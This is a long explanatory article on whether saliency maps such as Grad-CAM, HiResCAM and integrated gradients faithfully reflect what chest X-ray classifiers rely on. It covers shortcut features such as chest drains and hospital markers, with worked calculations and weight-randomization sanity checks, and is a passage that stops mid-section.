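# Do saliency maps such as Grad-CAM show what a medical image model relies on, and does shaping its features during training work better?

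## What would it mean for a saliency map to be faithful?

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts mattered to a model's output. In medical imaging, the output is usually a score for a disease, and the heatmap is shown with it. For example, a reader might see a chest X-ray labeled "pneumothorax, 92%" with a red patch over one lung. If the patch is on the diseased area, the reader will tend to conclude that the model found the disease.

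That conclusion can be wrong in two ways. The map may misrepresent the model's calculation, or the map may be accurate but the model may have based its score on something other than the disease. Most saliency maps come from methods applied to a trained model, the best known of which is Grad-CAM. Other research changes the training so that the model uses the right features.

### From image to score to heatmap

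An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The raw score, called the logit, can be any number, and a standard function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The model computes the logit from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. A computer repeatedly compares the model's outputs with known labels and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The chest X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 such parameters, and nobody could tell from reading them why one radiograph scored high.

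The adjustments depend on gradients, which measure how fast one number changes as another changes. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Many saliency methods take a trained model and compute the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels, or to values inside the network. A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change in its brightness would change the logit a lot.

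Most medical classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters across the grid it receives, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge. The responses of one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map. Feature maps become coarser through the network. In Zech and colleagues' network, an image of 224 by 224 pixels was reduced to grids of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of about 32 pixels on a side, although its value also depends on pixels outside that square.

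A vision transformer handles position differently. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra list, the classification token, in front of the others. In every layer, self-attention mixes information among all the patches, however far apart they are, and the classifier computes its scores from the final state of the token. By the last layer, the numbers that started out as one corner of a radiograph may carry information from the opposite corner, which makes any heatmap that assigns importance by patch position harder to interpret.

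A saliency method assigns a number to every pixel, grid cell or patch. Grad-CAM, for example, weights a network's feature maps by the gradient of the class score and adds them up. Software then stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image, converts the numbers to colours and overlays them. The stretching creates the smooth contours of a typical heatmap, which may be based on only 49 numbers.

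### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish this from encoding the feature. A résumé-screening program may encode an applicant's gender in its internal activations even though its score does not depend on gender. Likewise, detecting chest drains from an X-ray network's activations shows that the network encodes them, but not whether its diagnosis relies on them.

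*Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and what the model relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from the next property, a standard distinction in research on language models. For heatmaps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a more concrete definition, under which the explanation should pick out all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can therefore fail by leaving out a region the model uses or by including one it does not.

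Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information, and somebody will always find an input on which the two diverge. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. They also point out that heatmaps are based on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others and that the parts contribute independently. If a classifier responds to a drain only when the lung beside it looks dark, one number per region cannot show that the response depends on both together.

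*Plausibility* is agreement between an explanation and what a human expert would point to. Researchers often measure it by how closely the highlighted parts match parts that people have marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, or they ask people to judge the explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not.

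### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air entering the space between the lung and the chest wall. On a radiograph, the sign is often a thin line, the edge of the lung, separated from the ribs. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The tube is long, bright and much easier to see than the line. Many radiographs in a hospital's archive were taken after treatment, so drains and the label "pneumothorax" tend to occur together.

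One classifier might rely only on the lung edge and another only on the drain. A saliency map for either classifier might highlight the edge or the drain.

| The classifier relies on | The map highlights | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung edge | lung edge | yes | yes |
| lung edge | drain | no | no |
| drain | drain | yes | no |
| drain | lung edge | no | yes |

If a classifier relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung and the saliency map highlights the drain, the map is faithful. A radiologist will rightly object that a drain is not a sign of a collapsed lung, but the fault lies in the classifier, and the map shows the developer what to fix.

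If the classifier relies on the drain but the map highlights the lung edge, the radiologist is satisfied even though the map is false. The harm comes when a patient arrives in the emergency department with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain. The classifier gives a low score, and the earlier maps did not show that this could happen. The opposite error, a map that highlights the drain when the classifier relies on the lung edge, might lead a hospital to reject a sound model.

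The first and last rows of the table contain the same map, so the map alone can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by painting the drain out of the image and checking whether the score falls.

In practice, a classifier may rely on both features, more on one than on the other. A heatmap also marks locations rather than the features themselves. Where the drain crosses the lung edge, a single coarse cell of the heatmap covers both, so a red patch there could reflect reliance on either.

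### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Studies of saliency maps compare them with different things, and often report the result under the same word, "accuracy" or "quality".

An experimenter can test a saliency map's faithfulness by altering regions that the map ranks high or low and measuring how much the model's output changes. Faithfulness concerns the model as trained, regardless of how well it performs, as Poolpol and colleagues note about their own breast MRI classifier, which was right on only 57% of test cases.

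Comparing the map with a radiologist's marking tests plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. A good classifier with a faithful map should overlap highly with the marked lesion, but a classifier that relies on a chest drain can also produce a high overlap if its map is false.

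A third comparison is whether maps look different when the diagnosis is wrong, so that a doctor could use them as a warning. This too is separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The X-ray example shows that a faithful map can also be a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is correct. A classifier that relies on drains is usually right about patients who have them, so its map can look implausible when the diagnosis is correct. A classifier that relies on the lung edge can mistake a fold of skin for that edge, and its map is then plausible and faithful even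 though the diagnosis is wrong.

### Shortcuts in chest radiographs

The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Most documented shortcuts in medical imaging come from chest X-rays, because large public collections of them exist. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients, and software extracted labels for 14 findings from the written reports. CheXpert, from Stanford, holds 224,316 radiographs (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2021, *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*). VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam, is smaller, but radiologists drew boxes around the findings, so researchers can compare saliency maps with human marking.

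The usual measure of a classifier on these collections is the AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. A value well below 0.5 means the classifier tends to give higher scores to patients without the disease.

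Zech and colleagues showed early on how a shortcut can inflate this number. They trained a pneumonia classifier on pooled radiographs from the NIH, where 1.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

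To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

In that study, on average, about 36 of the 49 cells in the final grid were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Such a cue has no particular location. The same is true of image sharpness and contrast, which *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* identifies as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 radiographs. A heatmap can only highlight locations, so it has no correct region to highlight when a cue is spread across the whole image.

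The other classic case is COVID-19 detection. Many early classifiers were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps, made with Expected Gradients rather than Grad-CAM, often highlighted the left-right markers and the image edges.

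The researchers also swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, which lowered the logit of the positive image by 5.63 and raised that of the negative one by 13.85. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The experiment meets the definition of reliance because it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image alone, but the published figures come from a single pair of images. The models probably did little direct harm, because DeGrave judged their clinical use to be "rare or nonexistent" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

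The chest drain example has held up better. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier that was trained on ChestX-ray14 and had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUROC mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap, 0.85 against 0.77.

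Such a gap is suggestive, but it could also arise if the treated cases were larger and easier to see. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, reduced this concern by using only small pneumothoraces. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, with a simple classifier on top. When a chest tube was visible, the best model detected over 95% of the cases. Without one, all eight did no better than guessing until the researchers trained the networks further, and even then the results were modest.

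Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on CheXpert images in which drains and pneumothorax usually went together. The network's AUROC was 0.995 on test cases that followed this pattern and 0.23 on cases that reversed it. Given a patient with pneumothorax but no drain and a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax, the network scored the second patient higher about three times out of four. The test set had only 100 images, and another classifier had supplied the drain labels. Still, a ranking so far below chance is hard to explain unless the network relied on the drain or on something that closely accompanies it.

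### Inspecting a model and changing it

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, made from a finished model without changing it. It is meant to help someone decide whether to trust, reject or investigate a classifier. Even a perfectly faithful map that highlights the drain does not help the next patient without a drain unless somebody acts on it.

Training-time feature steering addresses a different need, which is to change what the model uses. There is room for such a change because ordinary training does not settle the matter. If the drain and the lung edge reduce the error equally well, then, as Fel and colleagues observe, they are equally good choices as far as training is concerned. Steering adds a further requirement. In their notation the quantity to minimize becomes

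*L* = *R* + *λω*,

where *R* is the ordinary error on the task, *ω* measures how far the model violates the requirement, and *λ* sets how heavily a violation counts.

Medical imaging papers repeatedly define the violation in one of two ways. Region guidance penalizes saliency outside an area marked as relevant, such as the lungs. A reliance penalty grows when the output changes as the network's internal activations move along a concept direction, which is a direction that corresponds to a concept such as "drain present". Other researchers change the architecture so that the explanation is part of the calculation. Here, "steering" means a change to training, after which the finished classifier runs without outside adjustment, although in language model research it often means editing a model's activations while it is in use.

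All of these methods still need to be tested for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an "inherently interpretable" model should face the same tests as a post-hoc map. Testing is especially important for region guidance because its penalty acts on the saliency map, so in principle a network could satisfy it by producing a different map while still relying on the drain.

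## How does Grad-CAM compute its map, and what does the calculation lose?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) turns a network's internal feature maps into a heatmap for one class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it to work on almost any convolutional network without retraining. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, which is little enough computation to run with every diagnosis.

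The network's head, meaning the layers between the feature maps and the logit, determines how closely the map matches the network's computation. With the simplest kind of head, the map is an exact breakdown of the logit by position before Grad-CAM discards its negative values. With other heads, the map can miss evidence that raised the logit or mark places that had no effect on it.

### The calculation step by step

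The user picks a class, such as pneumothorax, and a convolutional layer, usually the last. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer because its features are the most specific to the classes and still keep the rough positions of objects in the image. In their examples, maps from earlier layers located the object less and less accurately.

Let *z* be the logit for the class. The chosen layer produces feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, one per channel, each with *H* rows and *W* columns. *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) is the activation of channel *k* at row *u* and column *v*. The software then proceeds as follows:

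1. It runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps and the logit.
2. It computes the gradient ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) for every channel and position.
3. It averages the gradients of each channel over all positions, which gives one weight per channel: *α*ₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).
4. At each position it multiplies every channel's activation by that channel's weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero: *L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).
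5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and colours them.

A channel gets a positive weight if its activity raises the logit on average across the grid, and a negative weight if it lowers the logit.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative totals because they wanted to show only what counts in favour of the class and expected negative regions to belong to other classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with a box drawn by people. The error rate was 59.65% with the negative totals removed and 74.98% with them left in. This supports removing them when the goal is to find objects, but the comparison measures plausibility and gives no reason to think the resulting map is more faithful.

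### Where the map is exact

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM requires a particular head with two parts. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so all information about position disappears. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight *w*ₖ for the class, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*, the bias:

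*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).

The right-hand side is a sum over channels of sums over positions, and the order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding up the channels first gives one number for each position, and these numbers form the class activation map:

*M*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).

Adding up the map over all positions then gives back the logit, apart from the bias and the size of the grid:

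Σᵤᵥ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*).

With this head, Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute the same map, except that it sets negative values to zero. Raising one activation in channel *k* by 1 raises that channel's mean by 1/*HW* and the logit by *w*ₖ/*HW*, wherever in the grid the activation lies. The gradients in step 3 are therefore equal within each channel, and averaging them loses nothing. Each weight *α*ₖ is *w*ₖ/*HW*, so the weighted sum is *M*/*HW*, and the rescaling removes the constant 1/*HW*.

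Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this on a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with the pooling head. The network converts a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels into a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 channels. On eight radiographs, the map from the weights differed from *HW* times the map from the gradients by at most 0.0000153, and the highest value in the maps was 31.25.

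A grid of 2 by 2 cells with two channels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the first channel responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, with a class weight of +1. The second responds to normal lung texture, which counts against a pneumothorax, and has a weight of −1. The bias is 0, and for one radiograph the feature maps are

*A*₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and *A*₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]].

The means are 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The class activation map is

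*M* = [[4, 0], [0, −2]],

whose entries add up to 2. That equals *HW*(*z* − *b*), which is 4 × 0.5. The map accounts for the whole score: the top left cell contributed 4/4 = 1 to the logit, and the bottom right cell contributed −2/4 = −0.5.

Grad-CAM then replaces the −2 with zero, which removes the evidence that halved the score and leaves one bright cell at the lung edge. A second patient with the same *A*₁ and no response in the second channel would have the same map but a logit of 1, twice as high. The software also rescales every map so that its highest value is 1. A third patient whose only activation was 0.4 at the lung edge would therefore have a map that looks the same, even though the logit would be only 0.1.

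A user can recover the evidence against a class by reversing the sign of the gradients before step 3, which Selvaraju and colleagues propose as a "counterfactual" explanation. In the example, the resulting map would highlight the bottom right cell. The usual display omits this second map, so a reader sees a red patch but can't tell how much evidence there was against the class or how strong the patch originally was.

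Evidence can also cancel before Grad-CAM discards the negative values. If one channel contributes +5 at a cell and another contributes −5, the map shows 0 there, just as it would for an empty corner of the image. The identity still holds because the net contribution is zero. But the network responded strongly at that cell, and removing only one of the two features would change the score.

Chapagai and colleagues also conclude from the identity that the map is not an independent measurement of the decision, because it spatially rearranges evidence already in the score. A doctor who sees a high score and a bright patch is seeing the same evidence twice, although the patch's position is new information.

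The calculation is also exact only for changes to the network's last grid. Setting every channel in cell (*u*, *v*) to zero, while leaving the other cells unchanged, would lower the logit by *M*(*u*, *v*)/*HW*. Reliance, as defined earlier, concerns features of the image, and painting a chest drain out of a radiograph would usually alter many cells at once.

### Heads that treat positions differently

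Older networks such as VGG16 have no global average pooling. Their feature maps go into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in every channel. The same activation can then raise the logit in one place and lower it in another, and Grad-CAM loses that difference when it averages the gradients over all positions.

For example, a model could have a single channel with two cells, whose activations are 3 and 1, and a head that multiplies them by +2 and −2 and adds the results. The score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. The gradients are +2 and −2, so their average is 0, and Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 0. The map is blank even though the whole score came from these two cells.

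Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels:

*L*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) · *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).

In the example, this gives (6, −2), which adds up to the score of 4. In the next table, the activations stay at 3 and 1 and only the head changes. The table shows both maps before negative values are removed.

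| Weights in the head | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2 | 4 | 0, 0 | 6, −2 |
| +2, 0 | 6 | 3, 1 | 6, 0 |
| +2, +2 | 8 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |

In the middle row, the second cell has no connection to the score, yet Grad-CAM makes it a third as bright as the first because it applies a single channel weight to both cells, and that weight comes entirely from the first. In the last row, the weights are equal, as they are under global average pooling, and the two methods agree.

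Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, recreated the situation of the middle row in a full-sized network. They modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps had 14 rows, and permanently zeroed all connections from the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. After training on ImageNet, the network still ranked the right class in its top five for 87.0% of images. Nothing in the bottom 54 pixel rows could affect its output, but Grad-CAM highlighted objects there. The researchers also proved that in a small untrained network of this kind, with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the filters have anything to respond to, even where those positions are disconnected from the output. The proof covers only networks at the start of training, so the experiment is better evidence about trained networks.

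Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network that ends in one fully connected layer, when it is applied to the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradient of the logit with respect to an activation is the weight attached to that activation, so the products in the HiResCAM formula are the same ones the network adds up to get the logit. If the head has two or more fully connected layers, as VGG16's does, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee.

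Their recommendation to replace Grad-CAM therefore matters less for some medical classifiers than the paper's title suggests. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet are common designs that normally have the pooling head, and Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at their last convolutional layer. Switching methods would not change the maps for the DenseNet-121 described above.

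Averaging the gradients can change the map a lot in other cases. Draelos and Carin show maps for two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans. Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the problem occurs, but they do show that averaging the gradients can make a network appear to rely on the wrong organ.

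On ordinary photographs, the averaging tends to make the map look more convincing, even though it makes the calculation less exact. For most classes of object, paid online workers more often judged the Grad-CAM patch to be larger and more focused on the object. Averaging spreads the highlight over whatever the strongest channels respond to, which often covers more of the object than the network used.

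### A coarse grid of overlapping areas

Even when the arithmetic is exact, Grad-CAM loses some information, including fine detail. The edge of a collapsed lung may be only a few pixels wide, far narrower than one cell of the map's grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the thin frames of bicycles in photographs were missing from their maps, and suggested that a grid of 14 by 14 cells was too coarse to capture them.

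Zhou and colleagues made the grid finer, from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, by removing the last layers of GoogLeNet and adding one new convolutional layer. The error in locating objects fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, but the error in naming them rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

The map also doesn't show that a cell's value depends on pixels outside the cell's own square of the image. In the blocked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, only five of the grid's 14 rows are connected to the output. A heatmap would draw those five rows over the top 36% of the image, but they respond to things in 76% of it.

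Suppose a cell lies over the lung edge but its value comes mostly from a chest drain some distance away. Grad-CAM will color the lung edge. The map correctly identifies the cell that contributed to the logit, but a radiologist will wrongly conclude that the model relied on the lung edge.

Even a sharp map without this spread would show only where the evidence was. The DenseNet-121 has 1,024 channels, each responding to a different pattern, and the weighted sum reduces them to one number per cell. A bright patch over the upper lung could reflect the shape of the lung edge, the missing lung texture beyond it or the darkness of the air. A classifier that relies on darkness might fail on images with a different exposure, while one that relies on the shape of the edge might not, and both could produce the same heatmap.

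Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their map locates a cat but does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds. They suggest multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a finer, pixel-level map, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM. In their example, the combined map highlights the cat's stripes, but a person must still guess from the picture whether the network relied on them.

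### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM can be adapted to a vision transformer by treating each patch as a grid position and the patch's list of numbers as its channels. Chapagai and colleagues did this for a transformer that divided each radiograph into a 20 by 20 grid of patches, with 768 numbers per patch. They computed the gradient of the logit with respect to every number and summed the gradients over the 400 patches to get one weight per channel. They then took the weighted sum of the channels for each patch and removed the negative values. Grad-CAM averages the gradients instead of summing them, but this makes no difference after the map is rescaled.

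This transformer lacks the simple head that made the calculation exact. It computes its logits from the classification token, so the final states of the patches have no effect on them, and the gradients for those states are zero. The software has to take the patches from an earlier point. Chapagai and colleagues used the values that enter the attention step of the last layer, where the token collects information from the patches for the last time.

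Attention and several other calculations come between the patches entering the last layer and the logit, so the gradient can differ from patch to patch. Averaging it can then cancel or misplace evidence, as it does with fully connected layers, and the map no longer adds up to the logit. The map also leaves out the information that the classification token has already gathered from the patches in all the earlier layers and carries forward directly.

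Many researchers use the attention values instead, since these measure how much each patch feeds into the token. Poolpol and colleagues describe two common versions in their breast MRI study. One displays only the last layer's attention, which they consider a partial view of how information moves through the network. The other, attention rollout, approximates that movement by combining the attention values of all layers, an approach they consider empirically motivated but without a theoretical justification. Neither version depends on the class, so "malignant" and "benign" would get the same map unless the method also uses gradients.

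Grad-CAM's derivation is weak, but that alone does not show that it performs badly. Chapagai and colleagues judged it a poor explainer for their transformer, whereas in tests by Poolpol and colleagues it was among the best of seven methods and did better than HiResCAM.

### Other gradient methods

Several other methods avoid the coarse grid by calculating importance for individual pixels. The simplest, often called the vanilla gradient, comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that if the logit were a linear function of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would show its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients of the logit with respect to the pixels. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each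 pixel, so it measures how sensitive the logit is to that pixel rather than dividing the score among the pixels.

Vanilla gradient maps look like scattered dots. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which makes the maps much cleaner by altering the backward pass. Many units in a network output zero unless their input is positive. Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through such a unit only if the unit was active and the gradient is positive. The resulting maps have crisp outlines, but they no longer show the true gradient of anything the network computes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical.

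Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, left the gradient intact but averaged the maps from many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added. They noticed that the gradient at a pixel could vary widely between two images that a person could not tell apart, so its value at any single image may mean little. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best to them, and using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They judged the results mainly by eye and acknowledged that scattered dots in a map might accurately reflect what a network does, in which case smoothing would make the map less faithful.

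All these methods share a weakness called saturation. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but a feature can be decisive even when a small change to it barely affects the output. For example, a model with one input *x* might output tanh(10*x*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. At *x* = 1, the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.00000008, so a gradient map would show *x* as irrelevant. Yet changing *x* to −1 moves the output from about 1 to about −1, nearly the full range of the function.

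A chest drain could have the same effect. If a bright drain pushes a unit inside the network far onto the flat part of its curve, dimming the drain slightly barely changes the unit's output, so the gradient at the drain is close to zero. Removing the drain might still reverse the diagnosis, so the vanilla gradient map leaves the drain dark even though the classifier relies on it. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image helps only if the noise is large enough to move the unit off the flat part.

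Grad-CAM largely avoids saturation when the model has a pooling head, because only a mean and a weighted sum lie between the feature maps and the logit, and neither can level off. Saturation can still occur if the head has several fully connected layers.

Integrated gradients address saturation directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image that should contain no evidence, such as a completely black one, and change it gradually into the actual image. The method adds up the gradients along the way. For pixel *i*, with value *x*ᵢ in the image and *x*ᵢ′ in the baseline, the importance is

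(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*,

where *F* is the output of the network and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice, software evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points and adds up the results. The importance values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In the tanh example with a baseline of 0, the path crosses the steep part of the curve, and *x* receives a value of almost exactly 1.

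The result depends on the baseline. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets an importance of zero, however the network uses it. Air is dark on a radiograph, so a black baseline understates the importance of the air around a collapsed lung, which is part of the evidence for the disease. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used for their COVID-19 maps, uses many real images as baselines instead of one artificial image.

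No choice of baseline settles how to divide credit between features that work together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give the first input all the credit for the output of 1. Another established method changes the inputs one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input half. Both divisions add up to the full output, and the researchers call the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

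## Do saliency maps follow the model when its weights or its input are changed?

Grad-CAM's arithmetic is exact only for some networks, and even then only on a coarse internal grid, so researchers also test saliency maps by experiment. They either replace the model's weights and check whether the map changes, or alter the image and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

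A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease. If a saliency method gives nearly the same map for that network as for a trained one, the map is no help in finding out what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test called cascading randomization:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
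2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The procedure had 17 stages for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

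The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, usually black, so even random gradients produce a speckled copy of the image.

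Grad-CAM's passing result also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is 1 when they are identical. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers point out that if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the diagnoses were assigned at random, it would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

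### Why a random network can produce a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues worked through a very small network to show where such maps come from. The network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output with respect to the pixel at row *i* and column *j* is

Σₖₘ *a*(*i* + *k*, *j* + *m*) · *w*(*k*, *m*), with *k* and *m* running from −1 to 1.

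Here *w* stands for the filter's weights, and *a* is 1 where the response was positive and 0 where it was not. In an evenly bright area, the nine values of *a* around a pixel are all 1 or all 0, so the gradient is the same throughout that area. At an edge, some are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient takes a different value. The map therefore traces the edges in the image even though the weights are random.

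The researchers also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Many signs of disease on radiographs are edges, so a map of the edges in a chest X-ray would include the border of a collapsed lung and could look medically sensible without containing any information about the classifier.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the images and the task. Many test images show one object on a plain background, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to that object, and similar maps could be accurate for both. The study used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, because their maps highlighted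 the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network.

The result weakens the case against guided backpropagation as a method, but nobody could have used the maps in the original experiment to tell a trained network from a random one.

### The same test on radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test to radiology images in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images with each pneumothorax outlined and one of 14,863 images with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on each collection and judged the maps by four criteria.

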